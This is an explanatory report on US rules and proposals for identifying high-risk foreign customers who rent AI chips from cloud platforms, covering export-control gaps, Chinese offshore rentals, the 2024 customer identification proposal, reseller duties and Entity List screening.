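# Criteria for identifying high-risk foreign customers and AI training on cloud platforms

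## Why governments want to screen foreign customers who rent AI computing power

Cloud companies rent out computing power over the internet, including the specialised chips that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. A customer in one country can use chips in another without owning them. Since 2021 the United States government has been trying to decide which foreign customers of these services pose a danger, and what should happen when one is found. The criteria in its proposals and rules are who the customer is, who owns it, where it is headquartered, how much computing power it rents and what it does with that power. A customer who meets a criterion may be questioned further, reported to the government or refused service, or may have to wait while someone in the supply chain applies for a licence.

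The rules are mostly American because American companies design most of the advanced chips and own most of the cloud platforms that rent them out. The data centers at issue are often abroad, in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan.

### What a cloud customer rents

Cloud services come in layers. With Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), the customer rents processors, storage and networks and runs software of its choice on them. With Platform as a Service, the provider also manages the operating system and programming tools, and the customer brings its own code or data. With Software as a Service, the customer uses a finished program, such as web mail or a chatbot. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a company can train an AI model on a managed platform as well as on bare rented machines. A rule that covers only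 IaaS therefore misses some training.

A small customer can rent chips by opening an account, entering a payment card and paying by the hour. In 2026, the cloud provider Jarvislabs was charging $2.69 an hour for an H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and $3.99 for the newer H200. Training a large model takes a cluster of hundreds or thousands of chips wired together to work on one job, which the customer usually reserves by contract for a fixed term. Jarvislabs prices large H200 clusters from about $3.20 per chip-hour and offers terms of two or three years. At that rate, a thousand chips cost about $28 million a year.

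Renting large amounts of computing power is normal for AI companies, so a large order is not in itself suspicious. Cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Customers use these chips to train, fine-tune and run AI models. Training creates a model, which is a long series of mathematical operations whose results depend on numbers called weights. Before training, the model's output is close to meaningless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that during training, the developer feeds in large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the weights to improve it. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of a finished model using a smaller, more specialised set of data, and takes far less computing. Running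 a model, which engineers call inference, uses the chips to compute an answer to a user's question without changing the weights. The same chips can do all three, so a customer can lease a cluster for inference and later use it for training without changing the hardware.

### The gap in US export law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to China. In 2023 it extended the requirement to shipments anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese firm therefore cannot avoid the requirement by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore.

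In January 2026, the US government again allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, though sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips remained banned. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, criticised the H200 policy for adding to China's supply of high-end chips while remaining hard to enforce.

These export rules did not cover renting. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer on how its rules apply to a given case, concluding that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the export regulations. It issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014. The law firm Wiley explains the reasoning in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS understood an export to mean that hardware left the country or that someone abroad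 received software or code. A foreigner who used a program on a server without being able to download it had therefore not received an export. Under this reading, sending a chip to an operator in Malaysia is an export, but letting a Chinese company later run jobs on that chip is not.

In 2009 hardly anyone would have read that as a statement about strategic technology. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that the cloud industry built its compliance practice around it for nearly twenty years. During that time, cloud providers began renting out the kinds of machines that BIS was trying to keep out of China.

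The opinions left two routes open, one through data centers in third countries and the other through data centers inside the United States. For those in third countries, BIS could attach conditions to the licences under which chips leave the United States, and so limit whom the operator may serve. It did not historically use that power, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. BIS has much less power over data centers inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a company operating in the US, even the subsidiary of a foreign parent, there is no export, and so there is no export licence to which BIS could attach a condition.

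Reporters have documented many Chinese rentals in third countries, but Tan can say only that Chinese customers are probably using US data centers too. He suspects that Chinese companies prefer to avoid US data centers because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. If so, a rule that closed only the third-country route would make renting in the US more attractive, so he wants to close both together.

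Tan also lays out the case for leaving the gap open: rentals let Washington see what Chinese developers are doing, they keep customers on American technology, and threatening to cut those customers off gives more leverage than actually doing it. Renting does give the supplier some control that it would lose by selling and shipping the chips. Heim and Egan told the US government in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that a cloud provider can see and limit how much computing each customer uses.

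### Rentals on the public record

The rentals uncovered by the press were lawful when agreed, and the customers mostly appear under their own names. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan reckons that many chips is enough to fine-tune a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A month later Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, which are also Blackwell chips.

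Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their newest language models in Southeast Asia. Sources quoted by TechSpot describe a steady move offshore since Washington tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The two companies comply with the rules by leasing from non-Chinese operators. ByteDance's plans are the largest with a published chip count. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a cluster worth about $2.5 billion that Aolani Cloud would own and run, and to which Nvidia had no objection. Aolani told reporters that it was then operating roughly $100 million worth of hardware, and it was not clear who would finance the rest. An operator that grows twenty-five-fold to serve one customer is independent of that customer mainly in its formal ownership, but the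 export rules were based on that ownership.

Western companies also rent computing power to Chinese firms. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, credits the American company Oracle's dealings with ByteDance for the rise of Johor, in southern Malaysia, as the world's second-largest AI hub. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) expected the partnership to spread to many other countries. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that the British firm Nscale had about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers, which included leasing Tencent 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

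### How much computing power China rents

Policy papers often put China's rented computing power at 670,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The figure comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, The Substrate newsletter, 22 May 2026) and is the low end of a range that extends to about 9 million.

King used different methods for her high and low estimates. For the high estimate, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity set aside for leading US developers left about 11 million. Sorting through the remaining buyers reduced this to about 9 million that anyone could in principle rent. This is an upper limit on the capacity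 for rent and does not show who rents it. For the low estimate, she added up the rentals that journalists had reported. King considers the low estimate more likely if the reports are accurate, but her main conclusion is that nobody knows the actual number. If cloud providers keep count, as far as she is aware they do not share the number with the public or the government.

A total based on press reports can be too low or too high. It leaves out deals that reporters haven't found, and the Nscale story appeared six months after King's post. It may also include clusters that haven't been built yet. The four leases above with published chip counts add up to about 59,000 chips. Even if each chip equals three H100s, that is fewer than 180,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the 670,000 must come from other deals.

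Other estimates are similar. King cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that produced a figure of about 1 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimates remote access at 1 million for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press report. Smuggling, which cloud rules would not affect, seems to be about as large. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

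The percentage that rented chips add to China's computing power depends on the estimate of what China already has. IAPS writes that 670,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's computing power by about 60 percent, which implies a base of about 1.1 million. The Institute for Progress estimates a total of 4.6 million for 2026, including smuggled and rented chips. Using that total, 1 million rented H100-equivalents add about 28 percent to what China has without them. Either share is large enough to matter for policy, but the 60 percent figure that circulates in Washington is at the high end.

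The government has been looking for its own figures. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

### Two different worries

Two fears lie behind the criteria, and they point to different customers.

The older reason is hacking. Foreign attackers have rented American servers to steal trade secrets and personal data, to spy, and to threaten critical infrastructure. Sidley's *New Know-Your-Customer and Reporting Rules Proposed for Cloud Providers* (2024) lists these concerns as the grounds for the Commerce Department's proposal that year. Such attackers have good reason to sign up under false names, so checking identities is an obvious response. A threshold for computing power would catch almost none of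 them, because an attacker may need only a few ordinary machines without AI chips for a few days.

More recently, governments have begun to fear that rented chips will help a rival state build advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security later recounted that, when it first restricted chip sales in 2022, it had determined that certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services would use AI to plan and decide faster, run autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and watch their own citizens. The typical renter in these cases is a well-known company with a contract lasting years, so verifying the identity of a customer such as ByteDance accomplishes little. It is more useful to know where the company and its owners are based, how much computing power it has rented, and what it is training. The link to any army is usually an inference about how a commercial model might later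 be used.

Some supporters of controls also make a commercial argument that cheap access to American chips lets Chinese developers catch up with American ones and take their customers. Tan reports this argument alongside the military one. It would justify broader screening criteria, since it applies to any capable Chinese developer, whether or not it has military ties.

Fears about cyberattacks and AI training overlap because someone could train a model on rented chips and then use it to break into computers. For this reason, the 2024 proposal combined identity checks on all foreign customers with reports on the training of large models that could assist cyberattacks.

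### Chronology

- January 2021: President Trump signs Executive Order 13984 on the 19th, his last full day in office. It directs the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign IaaS customers, and its title speaks only of "malicious cyber-enabled activities", as Mayer Brown (2024) records.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which adds reporting on foreign customers who train large models. Trump revokes it in January 2025, on returning to office.
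- January 2024: The Commerce Department publishes the 2024 proposed rule on the 29th, to carry out both orders.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. Companies have until 15 May to comply. That month BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- January 2026: The House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS treat remote access to controlled technology much like an export. An earlier version had passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate, where Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons now back a companion bill.
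- November 2026: BIS issues an interim final rule on the 16th that requires licences for advanced chips used in data centers serving certain foreign-headquartered companies. It takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

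## Verifying who the customer is

Identity is the oldest criterion. The Commerce Department has a complete draft of a rule that would require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it has never put the rule into force. Cloud operators have had to identify customers to the government only as a condition of being allowed to receive advanced chips.

### What Executive Order 13984 ordered

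The January 2021 order called for identity checks on any foreign person who opens or keeps an account with an American IaaS provider. The worry was that attackers who had used a rented American server to break into a network could drop the server, rent another and destroy the evidence before investigators could serve a legal demand on the provider. Resellers make investigations harder because a foreign company can rent capacity from an American provider and rent it to others without recording who they are, leaving the American provider with no names to give the police.

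The order was therefore partly meant to create records that investigators could use after an attack. Commerce had to specify which documents providers would check, what information they would keep and who could see it, without placing an undue burden on providers. It could exempt providers that already followed good security practice. A separate part of the order allowed the Commerce Secretary to restrict the accounts of particular foreign persons or countries.

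Commerce took three years to produce a proposal. It asked for ideas in September 2021 and received 21 comments. Some commenters predicted that identity checks would fail because capable attackers know how to get past them. Biden's 2023 AI order then added the duties concerning foreign resellers.

### The customer identification program

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require each provider to write and follow a customer identification program suited to its size, products and risks.

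The duty would apply to every US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons are citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. American resellers would also count as providers, though a company that only resells could adopt its supplier's program. The definition of IaaS includes virtual machines, whole physical servers and free trials. BIS says it also includes content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which pass a user's traffic through another computer.

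The proposed rule would not cover foreign subsidiaries of American providers, because BIS agreed with commenters that covering them would go beyond the order. An American cloud company's branch office in Singapore would have to verify its customers, but a subsidiary incorporated there would not, unless it was reselling its parent's capacity. The rule would also exclude foreign companies that run their own data centers abroad. Tencent leased its chips from a Japanese provider and from the British firm Nscale, and the proposal would have imposed no requirements on either provider.

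A covered provider would first have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it, so an American start-up whose French founder holds 30 percent would need checking. The provider would also have to conduct "reasonable due diligence" on any customer claiming to be American, so in practice it would have to question all its customers to find the foreign ones.

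The sorting step has two weak points. First, an attacker who gets through it with a stolen American identity faces none of the later checks. BIS asked for comments on whether the data would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it was evidently unsure. Second, the American subsidiary of a Chinese company is a US person because it exists under American law, and its Chinese parent is not a beneficial owner because only an individual can be one. When no individual holds a quarter of the shares, the rule covers the account only if a foreign individual has substantial control, a phrase whose meaning BIS left open. This gap matters a good deal if the aim is to know which Chinese companies are renting AI chips, though it may not matter much for catching hackers.

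From each foreign customer, and from each foreign beneficial owner, the provider would collect at least the following before opening an account:

- the full legal name of an individual, or every name under which an entity does business
- a street address or principal place of business, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for an entity, the jurisdiction whose law it is organised under and the names of its beneficial owners
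- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, a bank account number or the address of a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses, which identify a connection to the internet, that the customer uses to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use

The IP addresses are the only item on the list that the provider can observe for itself, and it would keep logging them while the account was in use. They are also easy to disguise with a proxy service. BIS left out national identification numbers, which it judged unduly burdensome to verify and unnecessary for establishing identity. It believed that many providers already collected the items it listed. Commenters had told it that providers normally require an email address and a payment method, but that practices otherwise varied.

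The provider must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. It may use documents, other methods or both, and it chooses which documents to accept and how to test them. If these checks fail, or raise doubts about a company, the provider must find out more about the individuals behind the account, including those who signed for it. BIS asked whether it should require particular methods, such as confirming an email address or a payment, but proposed none. One provider could therefore comply by asking for a passport and a live video, and another by looking the customer up in a commercial database. This flexibility keeps costs down, but it lets an attacker choose the provider that checks least.

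The program must also cover cases where the provider cannot verify a customer's identity. It must describe when the provider will refuse to open an account, what a customer may do while checks continue, and when the provider will close an account after the checks have failed. The provider may put the account under additional monitoring instead of closing it. The program must offer some redress to honest customers who fail the checks.

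Providers would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and would let only employees who need the records see them. Customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and providers would recheck the information from time to time.

Once a year the provider would certify to Commerce that its program met the standard and that it had updated the program for new services and threats. The certification form covers the methods of verification, the tools for detecting attacks and large training runs, the number of customers and a list of foreign resellers. It also covers the number of accounts held by foreign customers whose identity remains unverified, with each account's opening date and planned closing date. New providers would file the form before serving any foreign customer. Commerce could demand a copy of any program within ten days,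 carry out its own assessments and request an audit.

The form does not include customers' names. Providers disclose those only when an investigator asks for them or in the separate reports on large training runs. The program would have given Commerce a description of each provider's foreign customer base, and so a rough idea of where demand came from, but it would not have shown how much computing power any particular Chinese company was renting.

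### The bank model

The proposal follows rules that have applied to American banks for two decades. Section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. The Treasury and the banking regulators issued the rule for banks in 2003. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2024) described the cloud proposal as requiring verification similar to that done by financial institutions. The wording is also similar, since banks must have a "customer identification program", form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is, choose between documents and other methods, and plan for failed checks. The proposal's 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners matches one that the Treasury set for banks' corporate customers in 2016.

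The two sets of duties differ in several places:

| | Bank rules | 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | Banks collect a taxpayer number from US persons, and a passport or similar number from others | None |
| American customers | Banks verify them like anyone else | Providers establish that they are American and stop there |
| Time of verification | Before the account opens or within a reasonable time afterwards | Before the account opens, though the program may allow limited use while checks continue |
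| Identity records | Five years after the account closes | Two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it |
| Foreign intermediaries | The foreign bank is the customer, and its own depositors are not | Providers must ensure that foreign resellers verify their own customers |
| Supervision | Examiners visit regularly | Providers certify yearly, and Commerce assesses those it considers risky |

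Bank-style customer checks work less well for clouds, mainly because of how people use clouds. A bank account usually lasts for years, so the bank can spread the cost of opening it over that time. A cloud customer may want one chip for one hour, which costs $2.69 at Jarvislabs. If an employee has to look at a document, the check costs more than the sale brings in. Free trials bring in no money, and some have no payment details to record, but the proposal explicitly includes them. Including them makes sense because an attacker can do as much with a free server as with one that costs a few dollars.

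Sign-up is also automatic: a customer fills in a form, software creates the account, and the machine is running within minutes. Verifying customers before opening their accounts would require either automated document checks or a wait. The proposal does not fully settle whether verification must come first. One paragraph requires procedures for verifying foreign customers before the account opens, while another lets the provider set terms for using the account during verification. BIS also asked for comments on whether to allow this early access. For a bank, a few days' delay in verification does limited harm because the money is still in the account, but an attacker may need a server for only those few days. What a customer can do before being verified therefore matters more than whether the check eventually succeeds.

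Large AI customers, such as a company that reserves a thousand chips for two years, negotiate contracts with the provider. Checking their identity costs almost nothing by comparison and reveals little that the provider did not already know. Checks are expensive for small, short-lived accounts, where false names are also most likely.

### Answering for foreign resellers

An attacker who cannot pass an American provider's checks can try one of its foreign resellers. Commerce has little power over a small hosting company in another country, so the proposal would make the American provider responsible. A provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written identification program that met the same standards for collecting data, verifying customers and keeping records. The provider would gather the information for each reseller's yearly certification and send it to Commerce.

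If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent attacks, the provider would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. Once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. Continuing to deal with a reseller that has no program would be a violation. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large capacity contract, twice the value could be far more than $250,000. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

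A provider can read a reseller's program but cannot tell whether the reseller follows it. The provider has no dealings with the reseller's customers, and the proposal gives it no right to inspect the reseller's files, so it would have to obtain that right by contract. Its duty to act arises when it receives evidence, which gives providers a reason not to look very hard. The proposal's definition of knowledge includes deliberately avoiding facts, but that is difficult to prove against a company that simply did not investigate.

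Resellers could instead pass their customers' identities up to the provider, but this would give their customer lists to a supplier that may also be a competitor, and many countries' privacy laws would complicate the transfer. The proposal avoids this for ordinary customers by sending up only the program and the certification.

The proposal is also unclear about whether a reseller's customer who resells again counts as a reseller. The rule's definition covers any foreign person who sets up an IaaS account to supply others, which could include a company two steps down the chain. But BIS's commentary describes a reseller as someone with an account at the American provider, which would exclude that company.

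Nobody outside the industry knows how much of the market involves foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security could not estimate how many there are because providers keep the number confidential, so it assumed that about half of American providers had at least one. This assumption is a weak basis for deciding whether the liability is proportionate. But leaving resellers out would give attackers an obvious way around the whole program, and the 2021 order had named resellers as part of the problem.

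### Exempting providers that deter abuse

Under the proposal, a provider could be exempted from the identification program by running an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. It would list red flags for its own services, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity or police warnings. It would monitor accounts for these and respond, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or notifying law enforcement. The board or a senior manager would approve the program, and the provider would keep it up to date. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether the program was good enough after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Cooperating with investigators would count in the provider's favour, as would joining a consortium that shares threat data in ways that protect privacy. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any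 time.

There is a good case for such an exemption. A stolen passport image may get an attacker through an identity check, but the attacker still has to scan networks or send malicious traffic, which a provider can notice whatever name is on the account. An exemption would also spare millions of ordinary customers from handing over personal data that someone might later steal. Many of the companies that commented in 2021 hoped for this kind of exemption.

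Other commenters opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the order's purpose. If an exempt provider keeps no verified identities, investigators will have only an email address and a payment record after an attack, as they did before 2021. The largest providers can qualify most easily because they have the security staff, so the exemption could remove much of the market from the identity rules. The tests for exemption are also loose, since Commerce would consider whether a program was of "appropriate" size and whether its response to red flags was "sufficiently robust".

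The exemption is poorly suited to concerns about AI training because its red flags are signs of cyberattack, and a company training a language model on a rented cluster would normally show none of them. BIS seems to have recognised this, because exempt providers would still have to report foreign customers' large training runs. Those reports must include the customer's name, address, payment details and ultimate beneficial owner, so an exempt provider would still need to identify its biggest AI customers.

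### A proposal without a final rule

As of December 2026, the proposal appears to be pending but inactive. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, was among those that objected. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, but the entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

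The cloud proposal is not prominent in the government's later plans. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists replacing the AI Diffusion Rule, setting up a process for copper tariffs and easing export controls on drones as the three main actions for BIS. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2026 regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include the proposal among the planned, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission is weak evidence that Commerce has neither finished the rule nor formally given it up.

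Part of the legal basis for these rules is gone. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the instructions behind the training reports and the reseller checks. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, which depends on the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. That emergency has been renewed until 1 April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could probably still finalise the basic identity checks. It would find the reseller duty harder to defend, although the 2021 order did call for procedures to verify "sub-lessees" as well as direct customers.

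### Identification in return for chips

BIS has had more success attaching customer identification requirements to chip exports. Operators that want the chips have a reason to accept these conditions, and BIS can apply them to foreign companies that the 2024 proposal could not cover.

In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its validated end-user program to data centers. A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved to receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required data center operators applying for this status to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented it. They also had to disclose their dealings with companies on US restricted-party lists and describe how much computing power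 each intended use would need. Cloud providers had to explain how they managed the identities and access rights of their tenants, the customers who share their machines.

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments reviewed applications together, and the operator's own government had to give assurances about how the technology would be used. Each approval came with conditions chosen for the case, which BIS said could include barring people who work for entities or countries of concern and capping the computing power such entities could use. Every six months, the operator had to report its stock of chips, how it was using them and its current customers. It also had to let American officials conduct on-site reviews.

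This comes much closer to identifying who uses the chips than anything in the 2024 proposal, because the government receives the customer list and inspectors can compare it with what they find. It suits an operator with a few dozen corporate tenants. An operator that lets anyone sign up online cannot list its potential customers, and the rule does not explain what such an operator should do instead. BIS expected about ten applications.

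The program was also open only to data centers in places where advanced chips needed a licence, excluding those in Country Group D:5. In 2024 that left mainly the Middle East and Central Asia. The Chinese rentals on the public record took place in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan, where operators could generally buy the chips without a licence as long as they had no parent in an arms-embargoed country. Those operators therefore had no reason to volunteer their customer lists.

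The other set of conditions came with the decision to sell H200 chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers exports to China and Macau of chips below set limits on total processing performance and memory speed. BIS used to presume that it would refuse licences for these exports, but it now considers applications case by case if the exporter supplies a list of certifications. Several of these concern people who would use the chips remotely.

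The exporter must obtain from the company receiving the chips a description of its know-your-customer procedures and pass it to BIS. The procedures must prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, by parties on US restricted lists, and for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote IaaS users that are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is there. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the recipient will not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The recipient must also not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

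Because the list is based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, it would include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. This closes a gap in the 2024 proposal, which focused on individual owners. The choice of countries excludes few customers, because the chips are going to China and most remote users of a Chinese data center will be Chinese. In effect, the list covers the recipient's main customers at the time of the application. A customer in Myanmar, which is in Country Group D:5 but not among the eight places, need not appear on it. The certifications contain no separate duty to update the list as customers change.

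The know-your-customer condition is also weaker than BIS suggests. BIS calls the procedures "rigorous" in its introduction to the rule, but the certification only has to include a description of them. Unlike the 2024 proposal, the rule sets no minimum data to collect, no standard for how sure the company must be of a customer's identity, and no required response when a check fails. A company in China does the checking, and the exporter certifying the result is an American chip seller that wants the sale. BIS promises to confirm the certifications routinely by any method it considers appropriate, but does not describe the methods. The rule also does not require the recipient to accept on-site reviews, which the data center program required.

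## Choosing which customers count as high risk

After a provider identifies a customer, someone still has to decide whether that customer is dangerous. Regulators can't look up a customer's intentions, so they rely on facts that are easier to establish, such as where a company is, who owns it and whether its name is on a list. A customer can look dangerous by one of these facts and harmless by another.

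A regulator could avoid deciding which foreign customers are high risk by restricting all of them. Tan, the Carnegie analyst, warns that this would cost American providers significant revenue and cause friction with other governments. Restricting only Chinese customers would cost providers less revenue, but they would have to work out which customers are Chinese.

### Six tests compared

| Test | Evidence the provider needs | Whom it catches | Whom it wrongly catches | Whom it misses |
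|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is in a country of concern | Address, payment details, IP addresses | Companies that rent openly from China or Russia | A hospital in Lebanon, which is also in Country Group D:5; a European firm's Shanghai office | A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore; anyone who uses a proxy service |
| Its owners, directors or users are citizens of such a country | Passports or other proof of citizenship | Individuals who rent in their own names; founders who have moved abroad | Students, emigrants and dissidents | A Chinese state company's subsidiary run by Singaporeans |
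| Its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in such a country | Filings for every company in the chain of ownership | Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese groups | Chinese retailers and game studios with no military ties | Firms in which no Chinese company holds a clear majority; independent firms acting for a Chinese customer |
| Its name is on a government list | The name and address, checked against the list | Companies that officials have already investigated | Companies with similar names; companies listed on poor evidence | New companies, and any others that officials have not yet noticed |
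| Listed companies own at least half of it | Shareholdings, in percentages, at every layer | Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies | Joint ventures that the listed partner does not run | Stakes of 49 percent; hidden owners; control by contract |
| It serves a military or intelligence body | Contracts, procurement records, the customer's own statements | Arms makers and army laboratories | Firms that sell an army office supplies; universities with one defence laboratory | Commercial developers whose models an army later adopts |

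Location is the easiest fact to check because the provider already has the customer's address and connection logs. Regulators can also apply a location test to the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Because American cloud companies also build data centers in those countries, BIS exempted companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as someone reports the shipments, but the exemption does not cover a Malaysian university buying the same chips.

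A nationality test is hard to apply to companies because the regulator has to decide whose nationality counts. A firm may have a Canadian director, a Chinese founder and engineers from ten countries. The 2024 proposal's list of customer data did not include nationality, so providers would need to ask foreign customers for more documents. Citizenship is also poor evidence of danger. The test would cover a Chinese citizen doing cancer research in Toronto but not a Singaporean managing a cluster for a Chinese state company.

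BIS has mostly relied on where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. It used this test in its 2023 chip controls, the H200 licensing policy and the November 2026 rule. The test requires no evidence of wrongdoing. It also puts an online clothes shop and an arms supplier in the same category if both are headquartered in China, so the regulator needs another way to tell them apart. The Senate bill uses its own category, the "foreign person of concern".

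Whether a customer does military or intelligence work is the fact closest to what the US government says it fears, but it is the hardest of the six to establish. Few customers will volunteer that they have a defence contract, and a cloud provider's compliance staff cannot search another country's secret procurement records. An army can also download a model whose weights have been published, without any contract with the developer. For most large Chinese renters, a provider would be unable to tell whether they do such work.

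### The Entity List

The Entity List is the US government's main list of foreign organisations and individuals subject to special export restrictions. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules usually needs a licence first. BIS created the list in 1997 to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons and has since widened it to cover anything contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests.

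A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the list. It needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has been involved in harmful activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The committee can therefore act before anyone has broken a law. It adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so one department can keep a company on the list even if the others vote to remove it.

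Each entry states which goods need a licence and how BIS will treat applications. The strictest entries cover everything subject to US export rules, and BIS presumes it will refuse applications. Some of these entries also cover certain goods made outside the United States. In a September 2025 listing notice (Federal Register, 2025), the committee gave this wider designation to two Chinese chip companies, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics and Sino IC Technology. It cited their work on chips for high-performance computing and AI, and added that Shanghai Fudan had supplied technology to Russian military users. Most cloud providers could not have found that out themselves, which is the best argument for using a government list.

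For cloud providers, however, the list has been more of a warning than a prohibition. It restricts exports, and BIS did not count renting out a chip as an export, so a listed company that could not buy a chip could still rent one. If Congress or BIS restricts renting more broadly, Tan expects the restrictions to apply automatically to listed Chinese firms and the subsidiaries they control.

### Extending the list to affiliates

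Until September 2025, a listing covered the named company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. If a listed company in Shanghai set up a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary could buy American goods until the committee found and listed it. BIS complained that it was repeatedly publishing new rules to add such companies, while listed firms could create more.

BIS replaced this approach with its affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2025), any foreign company becomes subject to the Entity List's restrictions when listed parties own at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions rules, reasoning that exporters already had to check for it. It applied the same threshold to companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List, a separate list of foreign military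 customers, or by certain people under Treasury sanctions.

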